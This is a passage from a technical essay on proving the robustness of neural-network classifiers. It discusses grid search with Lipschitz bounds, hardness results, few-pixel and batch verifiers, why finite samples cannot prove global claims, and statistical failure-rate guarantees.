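| Image | Label A | Label B | Label C | Drop for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Pixel 1 changed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pixel 2 changed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Changing pixel 1 causes the larger drop, so the algorithm checks the label of that image. The label is still A, and the algorithm sets the lower bound to 1. But changing pixel 2 alone gives label B, so the bound is wrong even though the algorithm evaluated the image that disproves it.

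This would be easy to repair. The network has already computed the scores for every altered image, so the program could check all of their labels. Alternatively, it could check that the lowest confidence on the grid is above 0.5, because the confidences add up to 1 and no other label could then have a higher one. With either check and a valid bound on changes between grid values, the lower bounds would be sound.

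Both weaknesses can make a network look more robust than it is, but not less. If the reported bounds have met at three pixels, there is a differently labelled image three pixels away, but there may be a closer one. At least one pixel has to change, so the small MNIST network's average of 2.1 pixels can be too high by at most about 1.1.

### The claim of NP-hardness

Ruan and colleagues also claim that computing their robustness measure is NP-hard. They leave the proof to the longer version of the 2019 paper, where the theorem combines this claim with a running time of order (n/2)! · (1/ε)^(n/2) for n inputs. They support it by counting the evaluations in a grid search, which gives a running time for one algorithm, but another algorithm might be faster. To prove NP-hardness, they would have to translate a problem already known to be NP-hard into this one.

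The running-time bound is also very loose. For 784 pixels and a spacing of 0.25, the formula gives about 10^1084, while trying every combination of the four pixel values takes 4^784, or about 10^472, evaluations.

The claim itself is probably true. Changing up to 784 pixels can turn one MNIST image into any other, so an exact algorithm for the L0 radius could also decide whether any input in the domain gets a different label. The Reluplex paper showed that this kind of question is NP-complete.

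### Proofs for a few changed pixels

Later verifiers replace the grid with proofs that cover every brightness value. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) notes that very little work had dealt with L0 robustness, because the number of pixel subsets is exponential. Its verifier, CoVerD, analyzes larger blocks of pixels, chosen so that every subset of the required size lies inside at least one block. If CoVerD proves that the label stays the same however the pixels in a block vary, that proof covers every subset in the block.

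For example, four pixels numbered 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs. The blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} contain all of them, so three proofs are enough. Larger blocks cover more subsets but are harder to prove safe, since more pixels can vary at once. CoVerD therefore predicts the block sizes of several possible coverings and chooses one before constructing it.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can sometimes prove all subsets safe in one step. It computes a linear lower bound on the original label's lead. Each pixel contributes separately to a linear function, so the worst five pixels are those that can reduce the bound most. If the bound is 3 for the original image and those five pixels can reduce it by at most 1.8 in total, the lead stays at or above 1.2 for all 2.4 trillion subsets.

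If the bound is too loose, FocusBranch splits the problem. It can require some of the changed pixels to come from a particular set, then shrink that set or fix more of the pixels. If it has fixed all five pixels and still has no proof, it passes that case to a MILP solver, which decides it exactly. The method is sound and complete if the solver is, although an individual image can still take too long.

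Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on 100 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. With up to five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional ones, in 151 seconds. The best earlier method verified 42.5% and 61.4%. A grid with four values per pixel would need 2.5 × 10^15 evaluations for a single MNIST image and would give no guarantee without a Lipschitz constant. Exhaustive grid search therefore no longer seems a good way to obtain lower bounds in L0, though the greedy search for upper bounds still takes little compute.

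### Verifying similar images together

Ruan and colleagues process many images in parallel, but each image still needs its own search. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes a verifier, BaVerLy, that can use one proof for several images. It determines whether the network is locally robust, under L∞ distance, at each image in a given set.

Verifying a single region drawn around several similar images does not work well even on MNIST, where the two closest test images are 0.33 apart in L∞. That is typically much more than the distance being checked, so the combined region would contain many images that are not near any test image. Some of them might have a different label, which would make the proof fail even if the network were robust around every test image.

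BaVerLy instead combines the images partway through the network. Images with the same label tend to become more alike in deeper layers, because the network discards details that do not affect its output. BaVerLy groups images that activate similar sets of ReLUs, analyses each image's neighbourhood separately up to an intermediate layer, then continues with a joint proof for the group.

If the joint proof succeeds, every neighbourhood in the group is robust. If it fails, the solver identifies one neighbourhood that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that one separately and continues with the rest, reusing what it has already computed. A failed joint proof takes some extra time but does not produce a wrong verdict.

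Verifying images in larger groups takes fewer proofs, but each proof is harder because more ReLUs can switch. BaVerLy learns a good group size during verification by trying different sizes and using those that work well more often. This learning alone made it 2.5 times faster. Overall, BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying images one at a time, and up to 4.1 times faster, which reduced one analysis from 24 hours to 6.

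This saving is useful, but the total still depends on the number of images, and each proof still takes exponential time in the worst case. BaVerLy's advantage over the L0 grid search is that it gives a deterministic guarantee for every neighbourhood it has verified.

### What exact radii would leave open

Even if a verifier computed every safe radius in the test set exactly, the average could still hide very fragile images, as it does for the example network. Suppose two networks are each tested on 100 images. Fooling the first network takes two changed pixels on 90 images and three on the other ten. Fooling the second takes one changed pixel on 90 images and twelve on the other ten. Both averages are 2.1, but an attacker who can change one pixel would fool the second network on 90 images and the first on none.

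In the 2019 version, Ruan and colleagues say that global robustness "aims to capture the worst case" among a set of inputs, but an average does not capture the worst case. The smallest radius would, at least for the images in the set, and the share of images at each radius would be even more informative. Neither would require extra evaluations, because the algorithm already computes bounds for each image, and Ruan and colleagues plot them.

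The average is more useful for comparing networks. In another experiment, Ruan et al. trained seven networks on MNIST and estimated the robustness of each on 1,000 images. The most accurate network, at 99.41%, was less robust than the least accurate, at 97.75%. They conclude that too many layers can reduce robustness and that batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, may improve it. The evidence for these explanations is weak, since there were only seven networks and some differed in several ways at once, but the comparison does show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to robustness.

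These figures don't bound robustness for any image outside the test set, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges. The paper presents testing a set of images as a way to estimate global robustness and compare networks.

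## Why samples cannot prove a claim about every input

Wang and colleagues put the limits of test-set results down to coverage, since a dataset cannot contain every possible input. That might suggest that a larger or better chosen sample would be enough. It would not, if the method knows nothing about the network except its outputs at the sampled inputs. The argument has three steps:

1. A sampling method evaluates the network at finitely many inputs.
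2. For any such sample, some other network gives the same outputs on all of it and violates the claim elsewhere.
3. The method cannot distinguish the two networks, so it gives both the same verdict. If that verdict is "robust", it is wrong for at least one of them.

A method could avoid wrongly answering "robust" by never giving that answer, but then it could never prove that a network is robust. It could also test every input if the domain were finite and small. MNIST pixels have 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible images is finite, but at about 10^1888 it is far too large to test them all.

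### Hiding a bump between the samples

Only the second step needs a proof, which works by adding a narrow bump to the network's output. With one input, three ReLUs are enough. The example network is itself such a bump, centred on 0.7, with height 1 and half-width 0.001. With d inputs, a bump of height H around a point c is

b(x) = H · relu(1 − (1/w) · Σ [relu(xᵢ − cᵢ) + relu(cᵢ − xᵢ)])

The sum runs over all d coordinates and equals the L1 distance between x and c. The bump therefore has height H at c, falls to zero at distance w, and stays zero beyond that. Building it takes 2d + 1 ReLUs, which is 1,569 for an MNIST image.

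Suppose a method has evaluated a network F at a million inputs, and the claim is that no input change of size δ or less changes the output by more than ε. Pick any input c outside the sample, and make w smaller than both δ and the distance from c to the nearest sampled input. Choose H greater than 2ε and define G(x) = F(x) + b(x), where b is a bump built from ReLUs that equals H at c and zero at distance w or more from c. G is also a ReLU network, and it agrees with F on all million inputs.

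Take a point y at distance w from c, where the bump reaches zero. If F satisfies the claim, F changes by at most ε between y and c, so G changes by at least H − ε. This is more than ε, so G violates the claim. The same construction works for the confidence-based definitions, as long as F reaches the required confidence somewhere. The bump then goes next to a confident input and raises the score of a different label.

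Choosing the samples more cleverly does not help. A method that picks each input based on earlier outputs gets the same outputs from F and G, so it picks the same inputs for both. A random method also picks the same inputs for both if it draws the same random numbers.

For a fixed network, random sampling may still find the bump. If we draw 1,000 inputs uniformly from [0, 1], the chance that all of them miss label B in the example network is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. When they all miss, every sample gets label A, just as it would if the network output zero everywhere. More samples reduce the chance of a miss, but a narrower bump raises it. If label B filled only a millionth of the domain, 1,000 samples would miss it 99.9% of the time.

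G has more ReLUs than F, but for many architectures, knowing the size of the network is not enough to rule out the bump. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) examines how many samples an algorithm needs to reconstruct an unknown network with an error of at most ε at every input, if it is given the number of layers, the maximum width and a limit on the weights. The minimum grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers. For 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 neurons and weights no larger than 2, the paper's formula gives about 10^160 samples for an error of 1/1024.

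The proof also uses bumps. If there are too few samples, some bump fits between them, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a network with that bump from one that always outputs zero. The same problem affects a test of whether the output ever exceeds some limit. The bound holds for adaptive and random sampling too. But if an algorithm only needs a small average error, a number of samples that grows polynomially can be enough.

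Trained networks can have such bumps without anyone putting them there. In one example from Berner and colleagues, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a one-dimensional function had an average error of 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, or 68 times the average. In another experiment, the function to be learned was a network with random weights, and the largest errors came from spikes between the samples.

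### What a sampled counterexample proves

Sampling is much more useful for refuting a claim about every input than for proving one, because a single counterexample proves the claim false. In the example network, h(0.699) = 0 and h(0.700) = 1. These two evaluations disprove the claim that a change of 0.001 in the input never changes the output by more than 0.5.

A counterexample disproves global robustness even if it is atypical, and anyone can check it by running the network on the same inputs, however the method found it. A sampling method can therefore be sound when it returns "not robust", but not when it returns "robust" based on outputs alone.

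### Adding a Lipschitz constant

However, a verifier usually has the network's weights as well as its outputs. From the weights it can derive an upper bound K on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how narrow a bump can be. A bump of height H and half-width w has slope H/w, so w must be at least H/K. Samples less than H/K apart can therefore support a proof. Ruan and colleagues use this idea in their grid search.

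Suppose we divide the domain of the example network into 1,000 cells of width 0.001 and evaluate h at the centre of each. All 1,000 centres get label A. Since K is 1000 and no input is more than 0.0005 from the centre of its cell, h can exceed its value at the centre by at most 0.5 within each cell.

| Centre of the cell | h at the centre | Upper bound on h in the cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
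| 0.6985 | 0 | 0.5 | label A proved |
| 0.6995 | 0.5 | 1.0 | undecided |
| 0.7005 | 0.5 | 1.0 | undecided |
| 0.7015 | 0 | 0.5 | label A proved |

The other 996 cells also have h = 0 at the centre. The proof therefore certifies 998 cells and flags the two that contain label B. (It only just succeeds, because label B requires h to exceed 0.5.)

This does not contradict the impossibility argument, because K constrains the network at every input, and no finite set of outputs could have established it. If we instead estimate K from the steepest slope between samples, we again have no guarantee about the inputs we did not sample. With 1,000 random samples, there is a 14% chance that none falls between 0.699 and 0.701. Every sampled output is then zero, so the estimated K is zero, and we wrongly conclude that the network is constant.

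The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose the chosen label leads by γ at every cell's centre, and that lead can shrink by at most K per unit of L∞ distance. A cell of width s is then safe if K·s/2 ≤ γ, so each axis needs K/(2γ) cells and the whole domain needs (K/(2γ))^d for d inputs. With the example's values, K = 1000 and γ = 0.5, one input takes 1,000 evaluations, five take 10^15 and ten take 10^30. At a billion evaluations per second, five inputs would take 12 days and ten would take about 30 trillion years.

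Berner and colleagues use a similar covering argument to show that exponentially many samples also suffice for networks with bounded weights. They suspect that neither the upper nor the lower bound on the number of samples is the best possible, and the two are still far apart.

Using a separate constant for each part of the domain can reduce the number of evaluations. In the example network, the slope is zero from 0 to 0.699, so one evaluation determines the output on that whole interval. But proving that the slope is zero there requires analysing the region. The method is then region-based, with a sample at the centre of each region.

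### How hard the constant is to compute

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prove in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. They show that a fast algorithm for this problem could also maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

Approximating the constant is difficult too. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows this for L1 and L∞ distance, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good estimate for every network. The error factor such an algorithm guarantees must grow almost in proportion to the length of the network's description.

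Verifying a wide network can be slow even when it has few inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the running time for a network with n neurons, d inputs and a fixed number of layers must involve a power of n that grows with d. This rules out running times such as 2^d · n³, which would be practical for small d. Listing all the linear pieces, which takes time of order n^d for one hidden layer, is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case. With 1,000 neurons and five inputs, n^d is 10^15.

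Even a network with a single input can be hard to analyze if it is deep, because its layers can fold the domain into exponentially many pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of every such network to within a factor below 22/21 (an error of about 5%).

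Networks whose output is a convex function of the input can be an exception. Froese and colleagues show that the L1 constant of these networks can be computed in polynomial time, but *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) reports that the problem stays hard for ordinary straight-line distance.

These results concern exact values and close approximations, but a covering proof can use any valid upper bound. The simplest bound is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the example network the norms are √3 and 1,000·√6, so the bound is about 4,243, while the true constant is 1,000. The proof would then need 4,243 cells instead of 1,000. With five inputs, a bound this loose would multiply the number of cells by about 1,400.

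Results can be much worse for real networks. Scaman and Virmaux compared the product bound with their tighter estimate, SeqLip, and with the steepest slope they found by searching.

| Network | Product of norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 4 layers | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 2 inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |

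A grid search comes close to the true constant when the network has only two inputs, so SeqLip's estimate is about 144 times too high for the ten-layer network in the second row. A covering proof that used this estimate would need about 21,000 times as many cells as one that used the true constant. The search is less reliable for MNIST, where the true constant may be well above the value in the last column.

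For AlexNet, the product bound is 36 million and SeqLip gives about 5 million. Scaman and Virmaux say it is an open question whether these values are close to the truth. (For large networks they use a faster version of SeqLip that can come out slightly too low, so a strict proof would have to use the product bound.)

### Verifying a ball around each sample

Another approach is to prove a property of the neighbourhood of each sample. A local verifier can show that the network gives every input within 0.1 of an image the same label, so each verified sample covers infinitely many inputs.

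When a network has few inputs, checking a region around each sample can cover the whole domain. With one input, intervals of radius 0.1 around 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 fill [0, 1]. For the example network, a verifier would prove four of them safe and find a counterexample in the one around 0.7. With five inputs, filling the cube [0, 1]^5 takes 5^5 = 3,125 L∞ balls of the same radius.

With 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the input cube. For most images the share is even smaller, because half of the range around a fully black or white pixel lies outside the cube. If every pixel is black or white, the share is 10^−784. Balls around all 70,000 MNIST images would together fill less than 10^−543 of the cube. Even with a radius of 0.4, which lets a mid-grey pixel take 80% of all brightness values, a ball fills only about 10^−76 of the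 cube.

We can therefore apply the bump argument again by placing the bump outside all the balls. Every local proof still holds for the altered network, but the global claim is false.

*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes a related criticism of how researchers report local robustness. It starts from the fact that every two-label classifier on a connected domain changes its label somewhere. Inputs at that boundary are not robust at any distance above zero, so if every sampled input looks robust, the sample has missed them.

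In one small example, a classifier with one input is trained on data at 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and its label changes at about 0.6946. Someone who checked only the training points would conclude that the classifier is robust to changes of up to 0.0054, the distance from 0.7 to the boundary. But an arbitrarily small change to an input at 0.6946 can change its label.

For each of 13 binarized networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a solver also found two inputs that differ in a single value and get different labels. This took between 0.24 and 158 seconds per network. Any classifier with at least two labels would have such a pair, so the result does not show that these networks are unusually fragile.

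The criticism is right about the step from local results to a global claim. But a verifier's claim that all inputs within 0.1 of one particular image share a label can be true even if there is a boundary elsewhere. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore go too far when they say that "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so" and conclude that the positive results of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, must be wrong.

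Their argument against certified robustness has a similar problem. The definition they quote requires a guarantee within "some set" around each input, and that set can get smaller near a boundary. They interpret it as requiring the same distance everywhere, which no classifier with a decision boundary can satisfy. In their own example, every input except the boundary point has some safe distance. Definitions of global robustness that exempt low-confidence inputs also avoid the criticism, because they do not require inputs at the boundary to keep their label.

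### Whether only realistic inputs matter

Covering only a tiny share of the 784-dimensional cube's volume may not matter, because almost all of the cube is noise. Realistic images probably lie on or near a much smaller surface, called the data manifold. If ten numbers were enough to describe every realistic digit, a grid with ten parts per axis would have 10^10 cells on this surface, compared with 10^784 in the full cube.

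This is a good reason to want claims about realistic inputs, but samples still cannot prove them. The manifold contains far more inputs than anyone can test, and a bump can occur at a realistic image that is not in the sample.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found errors of this kind in an artificial problem where the manifold has an exact formula. Every input lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, centred on the origin with radius 1 or 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere it is on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million random ones. A gradient search restricted to the two spheres still found misclassified points, all of them valid inputs.

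The errors were also close to ordinary inputs. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The space between the samples was therefore large enough to contain many errors.

Gilmer and colleagues explain this with a theorem about spheres in many dimensions. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the bound to only 0.23.

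Checking the weights of a simpler network revealed that it makes errors, which sampling had missed. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every input correctly if and only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 20 million random ones, but 325 of its coefficients were outside the range, so it must misclassify some inputs. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at 10^−20 in the text and 10^−11 in a figure caption. Even at the higher rate, random sampling would find only about one error per 100 billion samples.

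The results on these spheres may not carry over to real images. The search found no errors in the ReLU network when the problem had fewer than 100 dimensions, and the simpler network became perfect when trained on an unlimited supply of new points. The experiment still shows that errors can lie on the data manifold itself and that a very large random sample can miss them.

Photographs have no exact formula like the one for the spheres. Researchers can estimate a distribution of realistic inputs from data, but Izza and Marques-Silva point out that the data cover a negligible part of the input space, so the estimate may be wrong. A distribution also makes some inputs unlikely without excluding them. Izza and Marques-Silva suggest using explicit constraints instead, such as ruling out combinations of values that no real person could have. Such constraints seem workable for tables of personal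 data, but not for the pixels of a photograph.

An attacker who can alter a digital image directly is also not limited to the manifold, and can submit any combination of pixel values, including faint noise that no camera would produce. Leaving out inputs outside the manifold may be reasonable if the claim concerns accidental failures, but they are some of the most important inputs to cover if it concerns attacks.

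## The statistical guarantees that samples can give

A finite sample can show that a network rarely fails, but not that it never fails. Random sampling is likely to miss a narrow bump only if few inputs land on it, and the claim that failures are rare can still be true if the network fails on those few. Larger samples can establish lower failure rates.

### When every test passes

Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs drawn from some distribution. A random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is p₀ or more, this is at most (1 − p₀)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p₀, a tester therefore needs n tests without a failure, where

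(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀) ≈ 3/p₀

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| one in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

In the example network, 0.3% of uniformly drawn inputs can change label under a perturbation of 0.001. If we test 299 random inputs, there is a 41% chance that all pass, and we would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. We would wrongly conclude that it is below 0.1% only if 2,995 tests in a row passed, which has a chance of about 1 in 8,000.

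At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion uses produce 1,000 failures on average. Reducing that average to one requires a rate of one in a billion, and it takes about 3 billion tests without a failure to support a claim of that rate. Even at that rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure in a billion independent uses.

### Estimating the failure rate

If some tests fail, the tester can estimate the rate instead. Let X be 1 when a test fails and 0 when it passes, and let p̂ be the average of n independent results. For any s > 0,

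Pr[p̂ − p ≥ ε] ≤ e^(−snε) · (E[e^(s(X − p))])^n ≤ e^(−snε + ns²/8)

The first step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average. The second is a lemma by Hoeffding for quantities between 0 and 1. The bound is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so

Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). Keeping the error to at most 0.01 therefore takes 18,445 samples, and halving the error takes four times as many. An error of one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion samples, so this formula is a poor choice for rare failures.

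It is also wasteful when the rate is close to 0 or 1, because the results then vary less. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, recalculate the required number after every sample, using a tighter bound that depends on the results so far. If those results already place the rate between 0 and 1%, about 1,030 samples can replace the 18,445. (Their probability refers to random weights in the network, not to random inputs, but the formulas are the same.)

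Neither of the two basic formulas depends on how many inputs the network has or on its size. An image classifier with 784 input pixels needs the same 18,445 samples as the one-input example. The network's size affects only the time per test. At the speed of Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier on the network trained for provable robustness, testing 18,445 MNIST images would take 18 hours, and testing 3 million would take 122 days. For the network trained on adversarial examples, testing 3 million would take about 13 years.

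Images can also run out. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so even if all of them pass, the bound is only 0.03%.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas require independent draws. Three million video frames from 1,000 car journeys are not independent, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. If the network fails on one journey in 500, for example, the failures will cluster in those few journeys, and a sample of 1,000 journeys can easily include none of them or five.

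The distribution and the network must also stay fixed. If developers find failures and retrain the network on them, they need a fresh sample, because passing the same tests no longer supports the bound.

Finally, each test must give the right answer. A confidence interval around the adversarial frequency that Bastani and colleagues measured would not account for the label changes their search missed. To bound the true frequency, the tester needs an exact result for each sampled image, and computing these results takes most of the time.

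Many statistical methods avoid this by checking an easier property. They apply one random change to an input and check whether the label stays the same, rather than whether any small change could alter it. This check takes a single run of the network and always gives a correct answer, but the failure rate it measures is lower. In the example network, 0.3% of inputs can change label under a change of up to 0.001, but a uniformly random change within that limit alters the label only 0.1% of the time.

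Random tests can miss changes to an image that an attacker would find. Suppose an image changes label only if 20 particular pixels all move into the top tenth of their permitted range. A uniformly random change does this with probability 10^−20, so random tests will practically never find it, but an attacker might find it within seconds.

### Random pairs of close inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw both inputs of a pair from the input distribution. They call a network f probabilistically robust if

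Pr[ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖ given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ ] ≥ 1 − ε

In other words, for most pairs of close inputs, the output changes by at most k times as much as the input.

Their algorithm combines proofs with sampling. It joins two copies of the network, so that each input to the combined network is a pair of inputs to the original. Abstract interpretation, which computes with sets of values instead of single ones, then works backwards from the violations to a set of polytopes (regions with flat sides) that contains every violating pair. The polytopes may also contain harmless pairs, so the algorithm samples inside each one to estimate how many pairs violate the property. This is importance sampling, which draws more samples where failures are likely and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

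The example network shows why this helps, although it uses label changes, which their definition replaces with changes in the scores. Under a random change of up to 0.001, an input below 0.698 or above 0.702 certainly keeps its label, so all failures come from the 0.4% of inputs in between. If we sample only there, about a quarter of the tests fail, and multiplying that fraction by 0.004 gives the true overall rate of 0.1%. With 18,445 samples, the error in the estimated fraction is at most 0.01, so the error in the overall rate is at most 0.00004. If we took the same number of samples from the whole domain, the bound on the error in the overall rate would be 0.01, which is 250 times larger.

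Mangal and colleagues were still implementing the algorithm when they published, so they did not evaluate it, and there are no sample counts, network sizes or running times to compare. The algorithm also compares its estimate directly with ε, without a confidence level. Close pairs are rare in real data. None of the 50 million pairs of MNIST test images is within an L∞ distance of 0.1. The method therefore needs a mathematical model of the input distribution. If the real distribution is unknown, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard one, but the result then describes the standard distribution rather than the real one.

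### Reaching rare failures in stages

Another way to find rare failures is to approach them gradually. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define a score s(x) that is negative when the network behaves correctly and at least 0 when it fails. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, estimates how often s(x) reaches 0:

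1. Draw a sample of inputs and find the threshold that a tenth of them reach.
2. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the sample is full again.
3. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches 0.

The estimated failure rate is the product of the shares of samples that survived each round. If six rounds each keep a tenth of the samples and 40% of the samples in the seventh are failures, the estimate is 0.1^6 · 0.4 = 4 × 10^−7.

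Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has six inputs and comes with 500 properties, and exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of them can fail. With ten billion ordinary random samples per property, the researchers found failures for 164 of the 172 and missed the eight rarest. Splitting found failures for all 172, and a typical run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for ordinary sampling.

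Each round used 10,000 samples with 1,000 steps each, or roughly 10 million evaluations. Ten rounds are enough for a failure rate of 10^−10, or about 100 million evaluations in total. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out such a rate would take 30 billion tests without a failure.

They also ran it on DenseNet, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while drawing 5 million ordinary samples took about an hour. Each estimate covered random changes to one image, so it measured local robustness, but the framework accepts any input distribution, including one that covers the whole domain.

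A failure found this way is a real counterexample, but the estimated rate does not have the same guarantee as the two formulas. Theory cited by Webb and colleagues shows that the estimate is correct on average if the method can sample perfectly at each threshold and the scores have a continuous distribution. In practice, the sampling is imperfect because the copies stay somewhat similar after their random steps. When the estimate falls below a chosen minimum, the method stops and reports zero. In one experiment that minimum was e^−250, or about 10^−109, a bound too small for any practical number of independent tests to support.

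The example network violates the second condition. Its score is flat on 99.8% of the domain, so the threshold after the first round is the score of an ordinary input. Every sample passes, and the threshold never rises. Splitting works well when the score increases gradually towards a failure, but this network's score has only a narrow bump on a flat background.

### Testing against a threshold

Often a user only needs to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. PROVERO, the tool that Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) present in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, uses hypothesis tests to check this. The user sets a limit θ, a tolerance η and a permitted error probability. PROVERO returns "yes" if the true rate is at most θ and "no" if it is above θ + η, in each case with no more than the permitted probability of error. If the rate is between θ and θ +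 η, either answer is acceptable.

PROVERO saves samples by starting with tests that distinguish widely separated rates, and narrowing the gap only if the answer is still unclear. Suppose θ is 10%, η is 0.1 percentage points and the true rate is 30%. At 99% confidence, a single test needs about 870 samples to distinguish a rate below 15% from one above 25%, but about 4.6 million to distinguish 10% from 10.1%. For this example, Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO uses 4,246 samples in total, compared with over 55 million for plain estimation.

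That comparison makes the saving look larger than it is because it uses a loose formula for plain estimation. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with about 10.6 million samples. PROVERO still needs about 2,500 times fewer, but this advantage shrinks as the true rate approaches θ. In the worst case, PROVERO needs about as many samples as estimation.

The rate in their experiments is the adversarial density, the share of inputs within some distance of one image that get the wrong label. They tested 38 networks, the largest with about 50 million hidden units, and set time limits of 10 minutes per MNIST image and 33 minutes per ImageNet photograph. They set both θ and η to 0.1%, so a "yes" answer supports a density of at most 0.2%.

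### Scores for whole classes

Webb and Baluta mostly study one image at a time. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) sample both images and small changes to them, and calculate a robustness score for each class. The score is the probability that a random small change to a random image of the class changes the network's confidence in that class by less than δ. They set the largest change per pixel to 0.04 and δ to 0.07.

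The gRoMA experiment used 100 images per class and a DenseNet with 797,788 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. For each correctly classified image, an earlier tool called RoMA applied random changes, recorded the confidence in wrong labels and fitted a normal distribution to estimate how often that confidence would become too high. gRoMA then averaged the results for each class. The analysis took less than 21 minutes per class. The airplane class had the highest robustness score, at 99.91%, and the cat and ship classes had the lowest, at 99.52%.

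Levy and colleagues allow an error of 5 percentage points and report that the probability of a larger error is below 0.16% for ships and lower for the other classes. These probabilities need a closer look. Hoeffding's inequality for 100 scores between 0 and 1 gives

2e^(−2 · 100 · 0.05²) ≈ 1.21

which is above 1 and therefore no bound at all. The inequality needs 738 images for an error of 5 points at 95% confidence. With 100 images, the error could be as large as 13.6 points.

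They obtained much smaller probabilities by assuming that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their mean, as nearly all values of a normal distribution do. If they used the usual two-sided inequality, the figure for ships implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so the assumed range runs from about 86% to 113%. But no score can exceed 100%, and a normal distribution with this mean and spread would put over 40% of the scores above that limit. The real distribution must be lopsided, with most images near 100% and perhaps a few far below. A range calculated from 100 images cannot rule out those few, which matter most.

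The gRoMA paper justifies the normal distribution with a goodness-of-fit test from the RoMA paper, but a good fit for the confidence values around one image would not show that scores are normally distributed across images. gRoMA's guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about how the network behaves, despite the claim that it makes no assumptions about the network.

Even if the 5-point margin is correct, it is too wide to compare the classes, whose scores differ by at most 0.39 points. The airplane images were all of one type, the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data, so the result may not apply to biplanes.

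### Generated images

Real images are limited in number, but a program can generate as many as needed. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a probabilistic program that draws handwritten characters in 50 classes by making random choices about how to write them. The program produces meaningful characters instead of noise, and its distribution is known.

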